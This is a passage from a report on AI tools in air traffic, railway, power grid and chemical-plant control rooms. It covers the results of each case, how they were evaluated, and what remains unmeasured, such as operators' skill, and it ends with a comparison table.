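Both agents failed on safety even though they kept aircraft far enough apart. Trainees learn to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that remain safe even if a pilot responds late or the wind changes. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation. An automatic score that counted only losses of separation would have missed these problems.

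The grades seem reasonably reliable. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some performed by trainees and others by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, and they were as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees.

In an interview for *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by CANSO, the trade association for air navigation companies, Richard Cannon of NATS explained one early failure. The team had limited how far ahead an agent could plan so that it could keep up with the examination in real time, and the agent then did poorly at long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon blamed limited processing power rather than the agent's logic. Processing power cannot account for all the failures, because Hawk's grades improved after developers changed its rules to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft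 in advance. Slow computation is still a serious limitation, since a controller cannot pause the traffic while an agent computes.

#### The planned shadow trial

The next step was a shadow trial planned for 2026, which Karp and Iannotta described in the magazine *Aerospace America*. An agent would receive live flight data over a one-way link and send instructions to digital copies of the aircraft. Researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers handling the real traffic.

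In January, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) still listed the trial as an aim and described the live-data capability as under development. In March, NATS's update *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) reported prizes for the project but did not mention a live trial. By early December 2026, no public report showed that the trial had taken place.

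Even a successful shadow trial would test the agent on live traffic only until its decisions differed from the controller's. If the agent turns an aircraft that the controller leaves on course, the digital aircraft no longer matches the real one, and from then on the agent is working with simulated traffic. Researchers could reset the simulation to the live data every few minutes, but the trial would then test only short-term decisions.

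NATS (2026) reports that it used the digital twin, without the agents, to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025. Live deployment of the agents is outside the scope of *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), which predicts that the technology will be useful sooner in areas such as training and airspace design.

### Air traffic tools in use

AI tools in air traffic centres tend to predict traffic and leave people to control the aircraft. EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which controls the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany, uses machine learning to predict the routes flights will take, which often differ from their flight plans. Traffic flow staff use these predictions to judge how busy each sector will be, and they make the decisions. Engineers can easily check a predicted route against the radar track,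 but this does not show whether the predictions help supervisors split sectors at better times.

EUROCONTROL is also developing ARGOS, a system meant to automate more of the controller's work. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* calls it the closest any system has come to automating controllers' decisions. But ARGOS was not yet in operation when the paper appeared, and it uses heuristics (rules of thumb) instead of recent AI techniques.

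The United States has started on a much larger scale. The FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a contract in June 2026 that includes SMART, a tool for managing schedules and routes across the country, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The aviation magazine Flying reported that SMART would predict weather and traffic far in advance, starting with airspace at 24,000 feet and above, and that controllers would still be responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, reported the launch of the $875 million programme in September and critics' view that it would not solve the bigger problems in air traffic control.

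Alaska Airlines already uses technology similar to SMART to advise its flight dispatchers. One of its managers says in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that they were sceptical at first but quickly changed their minds once they saw the results. This is the airline's own account, and its dispatchers plan individual flights for one company, whereas SMART has to balance the interests of many airlines in the same airspace. After less than three months, there is little basis for judging whether SMART reduces delays.

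### Railway dispatching

Railways have longer experience with these systems, but their figures are less informative. ADA-PMB, Deutsche Bahn's dispatching assistant, proposes ways to limit delays, and the dispatcher decides whether to use them. Swiss Federal Railways has used its Rail Control System since 2009. The system forecasts train movements, warns dispatchers of conflicts, and can recommend a speed to a driver so that the train does not have to stop at a red signal. Much of this is conventional calculation, which shows that a control room can get good decision support from software that does not learn.

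Both companies publish punctuality figures, but these cover the whole railway, so they can't be used to isolate the software's contribution. In 2024, Swiss Federal Railways reported that 93.2% of its passenger trains were less than three minutes late, while Deutsche Bahn reported that 62.5% of its long-distance trains were less than six minutes late. The Swiss result is much better by a stricter standard, but it also reflects track condition, spare time in the timetable and the amount of construction work.

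A comparison before and after installation would be only slightly better, because milder weather could also improve punctuality. To measure an assistant's effect properly, a railway could introduce it on randomly chosen lines first and compare the delay that similar disruptions cause with and without it.

### Power grids beyond TenneT

GridOptions is unusual in giving operators whole plans for switching substations. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) found that tools for optimising grid topology were mostly used only in tests or for limited support. This fits the difficulties described earlier with unfamiliar layouts and with constraints that software cannot check.

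Control rooms have adopted AI more easily for forecasting. NESO's control room uses machine-learning forecasts of solar output from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit developer. Operators cannot meter most rooftop panels directly, so a passing cloud looks like a sudden rise in demand. Better forecasts let them keep fewer power stations in reserve. The AI is used only for sensing, and operators still decide how much reserve to hold.

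In 2025, California's grid operator announced a pilot of generative AI that reads equipment outage reports so that engineers don't have to search them for relevant details. Any time saved would be easy to measure, but it matters less than how often the software overlooks an outage that an engineer would have found.

China has tested AI closer to the control of the grid. Researchers at a State Grid institute reported installing a reinforcement-learning program called Grid Mind in Jiangsu province's control centre in late 2019. The program uses live measurements to calculate actions that keep voltages within limits. The developers' published figures cover the calculated effect of these actions on the grid, but not how operators responded to the program or how well operators managed without it.

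### A chemical plant under AI control

The clearest case of AI acting by itself in routine operation comes from an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan. In early 2022, a reinforcement-learning program from the automation company Yokogawa spent 35 days controlling a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The task was to keep the product pure and the liquid at the right level while making good use of waste heat. Conventional automatic control had not worked for this, so experienced operators had adjusted the valves by hand.

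The developers trained the program in a simulator, then checked its choices against past operating data and with plant staff before connecting it to the control system. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. The two companies reported that it had run stably through the seasons and cut steam use and carbon emissions by 40% compared with manual control. They also reported that the same model still worked after a maintenance shutdown, so it did not need to learn while in use.

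The 40% figure comes from the vendor and its customer, applies to one column, and compares the AI with earlier manual operation rather than a randomised control. Still, it is evidence of how an AI performs when it runs a process alone, which the formaldehyde-plant experiments never tested.

The companies present the reduced workload as a benefit, and it probably is on an ordinary day. But operators who no longer adjust the valves lose practice at a task that used to require experience. If the AI failed during a cold spell two years later, the plant would depend on operators whose skill at this task nobody had measured.

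### AI4REALNET's evaluation plan

AI4REALNET has prepared a broader evaluation protocol than any used in these cases, with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for power grids, railways and air traffic. It would cover some of what is missing from studies that report only delays or line loadings, but the project's summary of work up to September 2025 contains no results from operators.

Testing many indicators can also produce false positives. If the AI had no effect and the researchers tested each of the 62 indicators once at the usual 5% level, about three would appear significant by chance. The project can guard against this by naming a few main outcomes in advance, and unaided performance should be one of them. It should also report each company's results separately, since MAHALO's Italian and Swedish controllers preferred different kinds of advice.

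### The cases side by side

| Case and setting | Who decides | Does the AI learn from use? | Result, and whose figures | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copenhagen alerts**, randomised trial on live calls | Call-taker | No | 93.1% of flagged arrests recognised with alerts, 90.5% without (researchers) | Harm from false alerts; call-takers' learning |
| **Swedish ambulance priority**, randomised trial on live work | Ambulance dispatcher | Retrained twice on patient records | 68.3% correct with AI, 62.5% without (researchers) | Dispatchers' skill before and after |
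| **Project Bluebird**, simulation | AI agent | No; developers revise it | Best agent satisfactory in three areas of four (NATS assessor) | Live traffic; work with controllers |
| **Maastricht route prediction**, routine use | Traffic-flow staff | Not from operators' choices | Accuracy checked against flown routes (operator) | Effect on staffing and sector decisions |
| **SMART**, first months of use | Traffic managers and controllers | Unclear | No outcome figures yet | Delays, workload and learning |
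| **ADA-PMB**, German railways | Train dispatcher | Unclear | Only network-wide punctuality (operator) | The assistant's own effect; dispatchers' skill |
| **Swiss Rail Control System**, routine use | Train dispatcher | Mostly conventional software | Only network-wide punctuality (operator) | The software's own effect; dispatchers' skill |
| **GridOptions**, first deployment at TenneT | Grid operator | No | Plans often cut loading by 10 to 20% (developers) | Whether operators decide better |
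| **British solar forecasts**, routine use | Grid operator | Not from operators' choices | Forecast error (developer) | Effect on operators' decisions |
| **Californian outage reports**, pilot | Grid staff | Unclear | No outcome figures yet | Missed outages; time saved |
| **Grid Mind**, prototype on live data in Jiangsu | Unclear | Unclear | Calculated effect on voltages (developers) | Operators' response and skill |
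| **ENEOS Materials**, routine use | AI, under supervision | No | 40% less steam than manual control (vendor and plant owner) | Operators' ability to take over |
| **AI4REALNET**, planned tests | Varies by design | Varies by design | No operator results in its summary to September 2025 | Effects on operators, including their learning |
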